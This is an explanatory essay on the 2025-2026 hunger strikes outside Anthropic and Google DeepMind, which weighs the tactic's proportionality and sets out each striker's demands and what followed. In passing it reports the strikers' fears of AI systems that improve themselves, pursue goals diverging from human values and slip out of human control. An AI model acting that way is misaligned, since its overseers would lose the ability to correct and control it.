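# Hunger strikes outside AI labs and other protest at the protester's own expense

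## What a hunger strike is and why proportionality matters

In September 2025 three men stopped eating outside the offices of two AI companies, Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London, to demand a halt to the race towards superhuman AI. A hunger strike is the public refusal of food, for a fixed or open-ended period, to press a demand or draw attention to a grievance. People have used hunger strikes for centuries, often against governments and from inside prisons. These men were protesting against private companies from the pavement, which changes much about how the tactic works.

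People often object that disruptive protest does too much harm for the good it is likely to bring. A hunger strike seems to be an exception, because the person who suffers most chose to protest. Whether it is one depends on exactly what the objection is and on who else is harmed.

### Forms of hunger strike

Activists define a hunger strike loosely. Beautiful Trouble's *Hunger strike*, an entry in a handbook of protest methods, includes any deliberate, public refusal of food, and sometimes of water, made as a moral protest. Doctors tend to use a stricter definition. *Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness* (Vanobberghen, Lafaut and colleagues, 2022), a study of the volunteers who looked after migrants on hunger strike in Brussels, cites one that requires "a substantial period of voluntary total fasting". Taken literally, that would exclude the Brussels strike, in which 45 people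 lived on sweetened drinks for 64 days. The looser definition is more useful here, as long as we also say what the striker is consuming.

The medical risk of a hunger strike depends heavily on what the striker still consumes. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a public hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany, distinguishes partial fasting (no solid food, but fluids, sugar and vitamins), total fasting (fluids only) and dry fasting (neither food nor fluids). A dry fast kills within about a week. A person of normal weight on a total fast survives for two to three months on average. Guido Reichstadter, the San Francisco striker of 2025, took water, vitamins and electrolytes (dissolved salts) but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, so his was close to a total fast. Vanobberghen and colleagues found that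 the spokesman of the Brussels strikers at first opposed taking vitamins because he believed that they contained calories and that outsiders would accuse the group of cheating.

Strikes also differ in how they end. In an open-ended strike, the striker promises to continue until the target gives way, and may die. Elliot Callender chose this form. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that Callender, 22, was on his tenth day outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he named eight conditions and said any one of them would end the strike. In a fixed-term strike, the striker announces the last day at the start. This gives up most of the threat but keeps most of the publicity, and a short term worries doctors much less. A solidarity fast supports another person's strike and can be either open-ended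 or fixed-term.

### Who pays

A hunger strike differs from a blockade in who bears the burden. Morgan (2026) describes how members of Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on AI as capable as human beings, have blocked the entrances to office buildings and chained doors shut. Employees cannot get to their desks and the company loses working hours. The blockaders may suffer too, and some have ended up awaiting trial, but the tactic works by disrupting other people. A hunger striker may do no more than sit on a chair with a sign, so the protest depends on the hunger he imposes on himself.

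The sociologist Michael Biggs finds it puzzling that protesters would hurt themselves. In *Self-inflicted suffering as protest*, he points out that strikes and sit-ins work like bargaining, in which protesters harm a stubborn opponent until conceding would hurt it less than holding out. People who hurt themselves seem to do the opposite. Biggs calls this "communicative suffering" and suggests that it can bring power by signalling commitment or by evoking anger or guilt. Biggs (2014) includes people who march long distances, go willingly to jail, provoke the police into hitting them, refuse to eat, or kill themselves.

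*Self-burdening protest* is protest whose main burden falls, by choice, on the protester rather than on the target or bystanders. The *external cost* of a protest is the part of the burden that falls on people who did not agree to bear it. A blockade has a high external cost and a fast has a low one, but not zero. A doctor who visited the hunger strikers in Brussels doubted that one of them, who was breastfeeding a two-month-old baby, could look after the child properly. The baby had no say in this. Volunteers, who had at least agreed to come, reported nightmares, and one junior doctor came home from her first visit and cried without knowing why.

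A hunger strike can also harm its target. Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go beyond 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. The classification therefore depends on who bears the *main* harm, and some protests are hard to classify. Lai (2024) discusses activists in Queensland who locked themselves to railway tracks so that coal trains could not run without maiming or killing them. Like hunger strikers, they put their own bodies at risk, but they used that danger to stop the trains, whereas a fast on the pavement does not block anything.

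### Proportionality, necessity and the chance of success

Proportionality requires that the harm a protest does is not excessive for the good one can expect it to achieve. In *Ethical tests for nonviolent protest tactics*, Singer and Skladany (2024) offer a version for everyday use, the "protest proportionality principle". They give some weight to turnout, but also compare the importance of the issue with the inconvenience the protest causes. They argue, for example, that when climate activists target works of art, even a small chance of making people see the need for change outweighs the disappointment of the tourists who came to see the paintings.

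If a proportionality test counts only inconvenience to other people as harm, a hunger strike passes almost automatically, because it inconveniences hardly anybody. It is harder to justify if the striker's own suffering also counts, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

Proportionality is easily confused with two related requirements. *Necessity* means that no less harmful means would do, and *reasonable chance of success* means that the protest has some real prospect of achieving its aim. Suppose someone fasts for three weeks to get a meeting with a chief executive, and the meeting would prevent a disaster. The fast is proportionate because three weeks of hunger is a small harm compared with the disaster. But it is unnecessary if a polite letter would have secured the meeting, and it has no reasonable chance of success if the executive was never going to agree.

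Proportionality and the chance of success partly overlap as requirements, since the expected good already depends on how likely the protest is to work. Treated as a separate requirement, the chance of success sets a minimum probability below which the protester may not impose the harm, however much good success would do.

Writers define necessity and proportionality differently. In *Expert Report*, an opinion prepared for the trials of two Canadian climate activists, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee (2023) uses "parsimony" to cover both limits. Necessity requires that the act be no more severe than it needs to be to avert the threat. Proportionality in the narrow sense requires that an act that would avert the threat not be significantly more severe than the threat itself. Brownlee adds that parsimony does not require success. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil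 Disobedience* includes both last resort and a reasonable chance of success in the necessity condition for violent resistance.

The last-resort condition is hard to apply literally, because protesters can nearly always try another legal step, such as writing one more letter. Brownlee addresses this by distinguishing two kinds of futility. Standing on one's head to cure cancer is absolutely futile, since it could never work. Throwing buckets of water at a burning house is relatively futile, since it might eventually put the fire out, but too late to save the house. She holds that in a grave moral crisis, the relative futility of the legal alternatives is enough to justify breaking the law. People who think dangerous AI is a few years away and that legislation will take longer will find the burning house a natural comparison, but people who doubt the danger will not.

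Critics also dispute the requirement that a protest have a chance of success. Its defenders argue that protest exposes society to risks, such as division or escalation, which only a likely improvement can justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the reply that disobedience can seem most justifiable when the situation looks hopeless and the government refuses to listen. A protest may also win a partial reprieve, as when people who cling to trees delay logging they cannot stop.

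Most of this theory concerns lawbreaking. Many writers start from a duty to obey the law, so they think anyone who breaks it owes everyone else a justification. A fast on a public pavement need not break any law, so the striker may have no lawbreaking to justify. The harm and the pressure still need justification, and the three requirements seem to apply to these well enough.

### Why AI makes the weighing hard

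The strikers fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than people and then lose control of them. Many worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that Michaël Trazzi, one of the London strikers, later told reporters that such systems could endanger the human race, even to the point of extinction. The standard reply to calls for a company to stop is that another will carry on. A *conditional pause* is meant to address that objection. One AI company promises to stop building more powerful models if the other major companies also stop. Trazzi asked DeepMind to make this promise. It is a smaller request than a unilateral halt, because the company gives up nothing until its rivals join. For the same reason,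 the promise may never take effect, and even if it did, outsiders would struggle to check that every company was keeping it.

If the catastrophe comes, the harm will be about as large as harms get, but nobody can say with authority how likely it is. Morgan notes that experts disagree about what the danger looks like and how likely any particular scenario is. Some expect systems whose goals diverge from human values, while others worry more about people misusing AI for war or to spread disease. The San Francisco Standard points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a public statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It is striking that the head of an AI company signed this, but someone could do so whether they thought the probability was 1 per cent or 50. The climate activists whom Singer and Skladany defend are in a different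 position, because climate change has already harmed millions of people.

Whether a hunger strike is proportionate depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people and, as a guess, that a hunger strike reduces its probability by a billionth of its initial value. If that initial probability was 10 per cent, the strike saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, which might well be worth some weeks of hunger. If it was 0.01 per cent, the strike saves only 0.0008 of a life in expectation and no longer looks worthwhile.

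Slightly higher guesses create a different problem. If the probability of extinction starts at 10 per cent and a protest reduces that probability by one part in a million, the expected saving is 800 lives, which would seem to justify far more than a fast. Justice Everywhere's *Is disruptive climate activism morally controversial?* mentions the view that people may override rights against harm if this is necessary to avert a much, much greater evil, and connects it with proposals to sabotage fossil fuel infrastructure. When the stakes are human extinction, proportionality alone rules out very little, so the limits on protest have to come mostly from necessity, the chance of success and the risk of making the outcome worse.

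Plausibly the best reason to take protest that mainly burdens the protester seriously is that a hunger striker who turns out to be wrong about AI has mostly harmed their own health, rather than wasting other people's time and money as a mistaken blockader would.

### Prison and pavement

Most of what historians and doctors know about hunger strikes comes from prisons, which are an unusual setting because a prison has custody of the striker and a duty of care. Its staff control the striker's food and movements, and the authorities above them can often grant what the striker wants. Beautiful Trouble's description of the tactic, in which the authorities must choose "between letting you die, and letting you go", fits prisons exactly. Anthropic has neither custody of a man on hunger strike outside its offices nor a duty of care towards him. Its managers can walk past him, and he is free to go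 home and eat.

Medical guidance on hunger strikes is written mainly with prisons in mind. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) is the main international text, and it notes that hunger strikes create dilemmas mainly where people are detained. Much of it covers problems that rarely arise in a street protest, such as a doctor's divided loyalty between the prison that employs them and the patient who refuses food, or the forced feeding of a competent adult, which the association condemns without exception. Other parts apply equally outside prison. Doctors should check that the striker has the mental capacity to decide, explain the dangers in plain language, and ask every day whether the striker wants to continue. A prison has someone responsible for this work, but a striker on the street depends on whichever doctor they can find.

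Vanobberghen and colleagues estimate that 30 per cent of hunger strikes take place outside custody, but add that researchers have studied few of them, partly because they tend to start without planning. Their Brussels case shows that the target of a strike can have great power over the strikers without locking them up. Belgian law allowed a migrant with a life-threatening illness to request a three-month residence permit, and earlier strikers had fasted until they were ill enough for officials to grant one. No comparable rule ties an AI company's decisions to a striker's health.

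Whether a hunger strike is necessary also depends on its setting. The World Medical Association notes that hunger strikers usually lack other ways of making their demands known, which is true of many prisoners. The AI strikers, however, could publish, lobby and vote. To show that their strikes were necessary, they need something like Brownlee's argument from relative futility, which depends on how fast they think the danger is approaching.

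### Four questions

One question is whether a protest has to be proportionate when the protester is the one who bears the harm. The answer depends mainly on philosophical argument, above all about whether harm to oneself counts. Another question is whether a hunger strike coerces its target, where coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off than they are entitled to be. Answering that requires case reports as well as philosophy, because it depends largely on what the strikers demanded and what the companies stood to lose.

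How much strikers harm themselves is a medical question, but the evidence comes from prisoners and from migrants in squats, so it has to be extrapolated to healthy volunteers who can stop at any time. Experiments and surveys can test whether the sacrifice makes the warning more credible. A fast may be a *costly signal*, an act that shows sincerity because an insincere person would not make the sacrifice. But a sincere striker can still be wrong about AI. Which hunger strikes won their demands is a separate, historical question.

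## The September 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street in San Francisco and stopped eating. Within a fortnight, two more men had begun fasts outside Google DeepMind in London, and a fourth was fasting on YouTube from India. According to Wilkins in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter said he and the London strikers had not coordinated in advance. The four men's demands differed quite a lot, though the press often treated them as the same.

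### Reichstadter outside Anthropic

Reichstadter, a father of two, used to own a jewellery business in Florida. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) and Zhou's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025) give his age as 45, as does Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), published seven months later. Zhou says that Reichstadter moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI, but Morgan dates the move to 2024. Morgan's date fits better, because Reichstadter spent part of 2022 protesting about other issues in Miami and Washington.

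The Miami protest was also a hunger strike. In April 2022 he fasted outside the office of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to press her to declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard reported that the fast lasted 14 days, but he told Business Insider that it lasted 15 and that he felt he could have kept going. Two months later he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court decision that overturned Roe v. Wade. He already had a habit of putting his own body into protests, so fear of AI probably didn't drive him to something he would otherwise never have done.

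According to Morgan, Reichstadter first thought in college that very powerful AI could do serious harm, and the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 made the fear more concrete. He joined Pause AI, a campaign group that rejects lawbreaking, and met Sam Kirchner there. Fortune reports that the group expelled both men because they wanted civil disobedience, and that they founded Stop AI together in 2024. By September 2025 Reichstadter was facing trial over a protest at OpenAI's offices.

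It is less clear whether he was fasting on behalf of Stop AI. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic's Headquarters*, presented the fast as part of the group's work. Morgan, who wrote later and after talking to him at length, says he had left the group in August amid internal disputes. His views remained close to the group's, though. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he told the Indian striker Samuel Shadrach that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to be built, while Pause AI says only that nobody should build it until they can do so safely. He did not ask for a pause, which someone who holds Stop AI's view would have little reason to request from a company.

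His last meal was chicken and pasta on the evening of 31 August, and by his own account he consumed no calories after that. Reports differ by a day on how long he had been fasting, most likely because some reporters counted completed days and others included the day in progress. For example, Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* gives Tuesday 9 September as his eighth day, but it was the ninth counting from 1 September.

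His public statement appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, in a post called *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. In it, he calls on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" immediately and repair the harm already done. He also asks them to do everything in their power to stop the race towards more powerful general AI, and to make sure that the public knows about the danger. The statement does not specify how long the fast will last, and it offers the company no alternative to stopping.

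Reichstadter told Zhou that he had written to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asking him to stop developing the technology and to do everything he could to stop the global race. If Amodei was unwilling, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain what gave him the right to endanger society. Business Insider reported that Reichstadter delivered the letter to Amodei's desk on the first day of the strike, while the San Francisco Standard reported that he handed it to a security guard in the lobby that day. Zhou gives the date as 2 September. The first day was Labor Day, a US public holiday, which might explain the confusion over the date. The San Francisco Standard's account seems more likely, since a protester probably wouldn't have reached the chief executive's desk.

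Reporters also recorded slightly different conditions for ending the fast. Business Insider reported that Reichstadter would stay until the company responded to his concerns, Wilkins that he would go on until Amodei acknowledged him, and The San Francisco Standard that he would continue indefinitely until Amodei agreed to a meeting. The Standard also lists three demands, in which he wants an explanation from Amodei in addition to a stop to the work. But Reichstadter told Wilkins on day nine, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation", which matches what he told Zhou about the letter. It seems safest to conclude that a meeting would have ended the fast even if the work had not stopped.

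Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes the dangers of AI most seriously. A comment under the LessWrong post defends the choice to protest there, and appears to be by Michaël Trazzi, who was about to begin his own fast in London. He granted that protesting outside the most reckless company would at first glance make more sense, but argued that a hunger strike would start more arguments inside Anthropic than elsewhere because many of its employees care about safety. He added that Amodei had spoken publicly about the risk and would look inconsistent if he treated the striker badly. Trazzi also thought that OpenAI's guards would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner, given Stop AI's history there, and that Reichstadter had a much better chance of meeting Anthropic's leaders than OpenAI's. These are reasons to target the company most likely to feel the pressure, which is not necessarily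 the one doing the most harm.

For the first two weeks, Reichstadter reported few problems. He told Business Insider after a week that he was "feeling good", although Briefly describes him a couple of days later as sitting hunched in a wheeled walking frame with a seat. He was drinking water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, sat with him one Friday and told The San Francisco Standard that she might begin a hunger strike too.

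In the day-16 interview he gave mainly personal reasons. He said he could not live with himself if he let society "sleepwalk into disaster", and that he wanted there to be a world for his children. He also cited the 1963 children's civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, where by his account the police arrested 5,000 schoolchildren and the sight changed public opinion across the country. The march is an odd precedent for a fast, because the marchers provoked the authorities into doing something ugly in public, and Anthropic could avoid that by leaving him alone.

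Morgan reports that he stopped after 30 days, which puts the end at about 30 September. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had responded to the strikers. In his closing statement, he called the AI companies a "malignant conspiracy" and the governments that protected them corrupt and inept.

### Trazzi and Sheremet outside DeepMind

Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud, France, studied computer science and AI in Paris, then did AI safety research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. He later began making films and short videos about AI policy. He began his fast on 5 September outside DeepMind's offices near King's Cross and said he was there to support Reichstadter.

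In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an account he gave to a reporter on his fourth day, Trazzi (2025) said he did not believe the models of the time could directly cause catastrophic damage. He was afraid of recursive self-improvement, and thought it more likely than not that companies would reach that stage before 2030.

Trazzi's request was also much narrower than Reichstadter's. His opening statement, which Remmelt (2025) reproduces in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, begins with a general call for DeepMind's staff to do everything in their power to stop the race. It then asks Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to commit publicly to pausing development of frontier models (the most capable ones) if DeepMind's main rivals agree to do the same. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*,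 that he wanted to ask for something that would make the world better and that Hassabis might actually agree to within a couple of weeks. He complained that many people had misunderstood him as asking for AI development to stop the next day. He later posted that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his open letter, and that he assumed Hassabis had read it.

Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join Trazzi. He had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis, because he had decided that the main problem was companies racing to build human-level AI and that technical work would not solve it. He had helped found the group Together Against AI. He repeated Trazzi's request to Hassabis word for word and pointed out that Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Unlike the other two, he said at the start how long he would stay, which was one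 to three weeks unless Google acted.

Trazzi began the hunger strike at Google DeepMind on 5 September, and Sheremet joined him on 7 September. Waite, who interviewed both men outside the building, reports that Sheremet arrived on Trazzi's third day. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* says that Sheremet stopped on 23 September after 16 days, which gives the same starting date. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* mistakenly reverses their roles, saying that Sheremet, 25, led the strike from 5 September and that Trazzi briefly joined him.

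Some DeepMind researchers and people from Meta's nearby offices came out to talk to them, while many more walked past looking at the ground. A 28-year-old student who passed the building every day told Waite he had never seen anyone protest outside Google or Facebook, and that he found the strike shocking and interesting. On day four, Trazzi said he was hungry and that climbing the stairs tired him, but that the support had given him energy.

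Three days later, on Thursday 11 September, he stopped. He announced on X that he had fainted and that two doctors had recommended he end the fast, according to The San Francisco Standard. Accounts of how long he lasted vary, but he had posted on 9 September that he was on day five, which would make 11 September day seven, six full days after he began. Reichstadter lasted far longer on a similar regime.

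Sheremet carried on alone. That weekend he and Reichstadter spoke by video call with a Standard reporter present, and Reichstadter coached him on what to take. Reichstadter also told him the biblical story in which Abraham bargains with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people can be found there, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity. Sheremet stopped on 23 September, well within the term he had set himself, so he did not give up early.

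### The fast in India

A fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, streamed his fast on YouTube and said he was taking water, electrolytes and magnesium. ThePrint called him a Berkeley graduate in its headline, but according to the article, he graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and completed an AI safety programme at Berkeley.

He probably began around 11 September, since ThePrint has him on day 13 and Reichstadter on day 23, though the two counts may come from slightly different dates. In his first announcement, *Day 1 fasting livestream in protest of superintelligent AI*, he promised to fast for at least seven days. A week later, in *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, he had raised the minimum to 18. Both posts say he would not fast to death. He added that he might consider it if there were a more than 50 per cent chance that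 superintelligence was less than a year away, and that the world was "thankfully" not there yet.

Shadrach wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research. He was open about seeking attention, and said that more subscribers to his channel would help both him and the cause. He was willing to fast outside an AI company's offices if someone could solve his visa problem and find him $20,000. One reader asked why any decision-maker would change course for a man who had promised not to starve himself to death. Shadrach replied that the fast had already clearly made his life worse, and that he wanted to reach the wider public as well as people at the companies.

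He may have struggled to achieve even that, since ThePrint found that the comments on his channel were more about his health than about AI. One viewer told him on day 12 that the fast was not working and it would be irrational to continue. He was still fasting after day 13 and wrote that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking" him. It is unclear when he stopped, and most of what is known about the fast comes from Shadrach himself.

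### What each demand would have cost

The four men asked different people for different things, and they attached different endings to their fasts.

| Striker | Whom he asked | What he asked for | What would have ended the fast | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter | Dario Amodei and Anthropic's staff | Stop frontier development and work to stop the race, or explain in person why not | A halt or a meeting | After 30 days, with neither |
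| Trazzi | Demis Hassabis | A public promise to halt if the other major companies do | Presumably the promise; no fixed term | On day seven, after he fainted |
| Sheremet | Demis Hassabis | The same promise | Action by Google, or the end of one to three weeks | After 16 days |
| Shadrach | The United States and China | A treaty to pause AI research | No stated condition, but at least 18 days | Unclear |

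The San Francisco Standard wrote that Trazzi, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies also paused. This is true of Trazzi, but Reichstadter's main demand had no condition about rivals, so Anthropic would have had to stop even if OpenAI, Google and others carried on. Wilkins notes that the company had just raised about 13 billion dollars from investors to develop AI further. Meeting the demand would have meant giving up that work.

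The alternative, a meeting with Amodei, was far easier to grant. It would have taken perhaps an hour of his time. Other campaigners would also have learned that a week or two without food gets you a meeting with the chief executive, and a reporter would certainly have asked what Amodei said. These drawbacks are real, but tiny compared with closing down the main business. Because Reichstadter was willing to accept either, a meeting would have been enough to end his strike. But it would have been far from what he wanted, since it would not have slowed AI development unless one of the two men changed the other's mind.

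It is harder to say how much Trazzi was asking for, partly because he worded his request in different ways. In his opening statement, he asked for a promise to halt the *development* of frontier models, but in his interviews with Business Insider he asked for a promise not to *release* them. A company that stops releasing models can still train them and use them internally, including to automate AI research. Trazzi feared automated AI research most, so a promise about releases alone would not have addressed that fear. The open letter referred to development again and specified all the major companies "in the West and China", which made the condition clearer but also harder to meet.

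The opening statement and the open letter also differ on what would trigger the promise. The statement says that DeepMind should halt if the others *agree* to do so, and the letter says if they *were to do the same*. Suppose three companies each promise to stop if the other two stop. They would all keep their promises even if none of them stopped, because the condition would never be met. All three could therefore promise sincerely and carry on racing while they waited for each other. If each promised to stop once the other two had made the same promise, the third announcement would bind them all. Trazzi probably had something like this second kind of promise in mind, since he told Business Insider that global coordination would follow if enough leaders spoke publicly. He also told Waite that he saw the statement as a first step, ideally towards a halt enforced by an international agreement.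 Such an agreement could settle who stops and when.

On either reading, the promise would have hurt DeepMind only later, if the other companies took Hassabis up on it and DeepMind had to either keep it or face the embarrassment of refusing. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so he may also have needed his superiors' permission before promising anything. Still, Hassabis had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, so he would have found it awkward to say that he opposed the idea in principle.

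No company could have granted Shadrach's demand, because only governments can sign a treaty. It makes more sense to judge his fast as a bid for publicity than as an attempt to bargain, and he more or less said so himself.

Reichstadter's case is the least clear-cut, because he said he would fast indefinitely until Amodei met him, then stopped without a meeting. Someone who read the announcement on day 20 could not have known he would stop, and might reasonably have believed he was prepared to die. Reichstadter himself may not have known whether he would stop. The San Francisco Standard described the fast as indefinite, but in the same report he said he was there to get the word out "as long as I can".

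## What followed: company responses and the strikes of 2026

None of the four men who fasted in September 2025 got what he asked for, and by Morgan's account neither company answered them. We can infer little from this about what happened inside the companies. Managers may have argued about the strikers for weeks and concluded that any answer would encourage another strike, or they may hardly have noticed them.

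### What became of the 2025 demands

Reichstadter's main demand was that Anthropic stop, but the company kept growing. During his fast, a Briefly headline gave its value as $183 billion. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Gazetteer SF's *Faced with global extinction, anti-AI protestors ask Anthropic to ‘please stop’* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a world record, and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

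In June 2026, according to TechSpot, Anthropic said that its Claude models could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, though people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth running. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said in its share prospectus that its technology had passed a threshold that calls for precautions against recursive self-improvement, the development Trazzi had said he feared most.

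Reichstadter did not get the meeting with Amodei that he would have settled for, but one smaller request has been partly met. His statement asked Anthropic to make sure the public knew about the danger, and Gazetteer SF reports that more than 90 pages of the prospectus deal with "catastrophic and existential risks". Disclosure law explains those pages much better than his protest 14 months earlier, because a company that sells shares has to tell investors what could go wrong and can be sued if it hides a risk it knows about.

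DeepMind did not answer the request for a conditional pause while Trazzi and Sheremet were outside, and in 2026 campaigners were still pressing chief executives on the issue. *Protestë në Londër për frenimin e IA-së së avancuar*, a report by the Albanian news site Albeu, says that more than 300 people marched through King's Cross in February, from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. They asked the heads of the main AI companies to say publicly that they supported a pause.

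By the autumn some of those executives had moved in that direction. The Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI* (2026) reports that executives and AI companies had called for a slowdown. In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed coordination across the industry and between countries, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed. These calls fell short of what Trazzi wanted, because a chief executive can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down without committing his own company to stop when the others do. The Los Angeles Times also presents the calls as part of a surge of anxiety that followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, not as a response to a hunger strike.

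The United States and China had not agreed to the treaty Shadrach wanted either. Protesters in San Francisco were still asking for an AI treaty in late 2026.

### What Trazzi says the London strike achieved

Trazzi judges his strike by other results. During the strike, he told a sceptic online that he was pretty confident it would do more good than harm and that he would be happy to look back on it later in the year. Some months later he released a 22-minute documentary about the strike and offered it as his answer. He also says that DeepMind employees supported the protest from inside the company.

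There is little reason to doubt that researchers came out to talk to the strikers, because the conversations took place on a public pavement that reporters were visiting. Trazzi is the only source for the reported support inside DeepMind and for his earlier claim that a close colleague of Hassabis had passed on his letter. "Support" could mean anything from a kind message to an argument with management. A striker made the documentary about his own strike, so it is mostly evidence of what he thinks the strike achieved.

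Reichstadter's statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. One commenter there wrote at the time that the fast was closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest. The commenter argued that a hunger strike works either by drawing public attention or by coercing somebody. In the commenter's view, this one plainly could not coerce anyone and was highly unlikely to draw attention, because AI safety was not about to become a public issue. The commenter predicted that the strike would mostly reach people who already agreed.

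The commenter was right that neither company would give in. The forecast about attention seems too pessimistic, since Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the strikes, and most of their readers have presumably never read an AI safety forum. AI danger also became a public issue within a year, though the fasts probably contributed little to that.

The best-documented effect of the fasts is on other activists. Morgan and TechSpot both report that Reichstadter's fast inspired Trazzi's, and Trazzi then organised marches. It is harder to say how much the fasts added, because Trazzi was already making films about AI policy and Reichstadter had been protesting for years. Both might well have ended up at those marches anyway.

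### Marches, and a fast at City Hall

In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi helped organise, brought nearly 200 people to Anthropic's headquarters on a weekend. Futurism reports that they then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and made similar demands there. The crowd included former tech workers, researchers and members of other campaign groups, as well as Reichstadter. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. The London march a month earlier was larger, but his claim could easily be true because earlier American protests were small.

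According to Futurism, the protesters called for a complete stop to AI development and demanded that Amodei publicly commit to a pause. The second demand sounds more like Trazzi's, although Futurism does not mention his usual condition that rivals stop too.

Over the summer, some campaigners began to give up on the companies and turn to politicians. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* covers a press conference held by Stop AI, the group Reichstadter helped found. Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser convicted by a jury over a blockade at OpenAI, told reporters that the group had already begun demonstrating at City Hall because the people inside were "the ones that need to stop those companies".

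*Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that dozens of people joined another march on 17 September, walking from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. There they urged Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare a local AI state of emergency. They also called for a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, and for employees of both companies to quit. Trazzi, again an organiser, said that industry leaders had asked the American government to regulate AI and that the government had rebuffed them.

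Reichstadter fasted again that month, this time at San Francisco City Hall. It is unclear when he began, exactly what he asked the city to do, or when he ate again. He may have been asking for the state of emergency that marchers demanded there that month, but Africanews does not mention him in its report of the march.

The change of target from Amodei to city supervisors gives a striker a better chance of a hearing, because supervisors answer to voters and spend much of their working lives listening to people who want something. But a city government has far less control than Anthropic does over how Anthropic trains its models.

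Head counts provide little evidence that the fasts started a growing movement. San Francisco had nearly 200 marchers in March and dozens in September. When Anthropic sold its shares in November, about 150 people gathered outside, but Gazetteer SF estimates that a third of them were journalists, which leaves roughly 100 protesters. The two later protests fell on Thursdays, when many people are at work, so the drop may not mean much. In London, hundreds of people turned out again in November for a protest that Albeu attributes to Pause AI UK.

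Gazetteer SF reported that Stop AI's press coverage had concentrated on a few high-profile protests, including the 2025 fast outside Anthropic, and that the group had struggled to gain support in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew. About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn. Coverage of the hunger strike does not seem to have made people want to join it. In December, Pho still saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures.

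### Elliot Callender outside Anthropic

Callender began his daily updates on 23 November 2026, four days after the share sale. He had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months, according to Davis. A photograph in Pho's report shows him on day eight with a sign asking the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea", a play on the initials of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

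Reichstadter had gone into his fast with a demand and a vague idea of how long he would last. Callender published a list. Any one of the eight conditions that TechSpot reports would end the strike:

| What would end the strike | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral AI treaty | Anthropic |
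| Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | National governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country | The governor or the president |
| Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
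| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody, by choice |
| His health falls past limits that he has set | Nobody, by choice |

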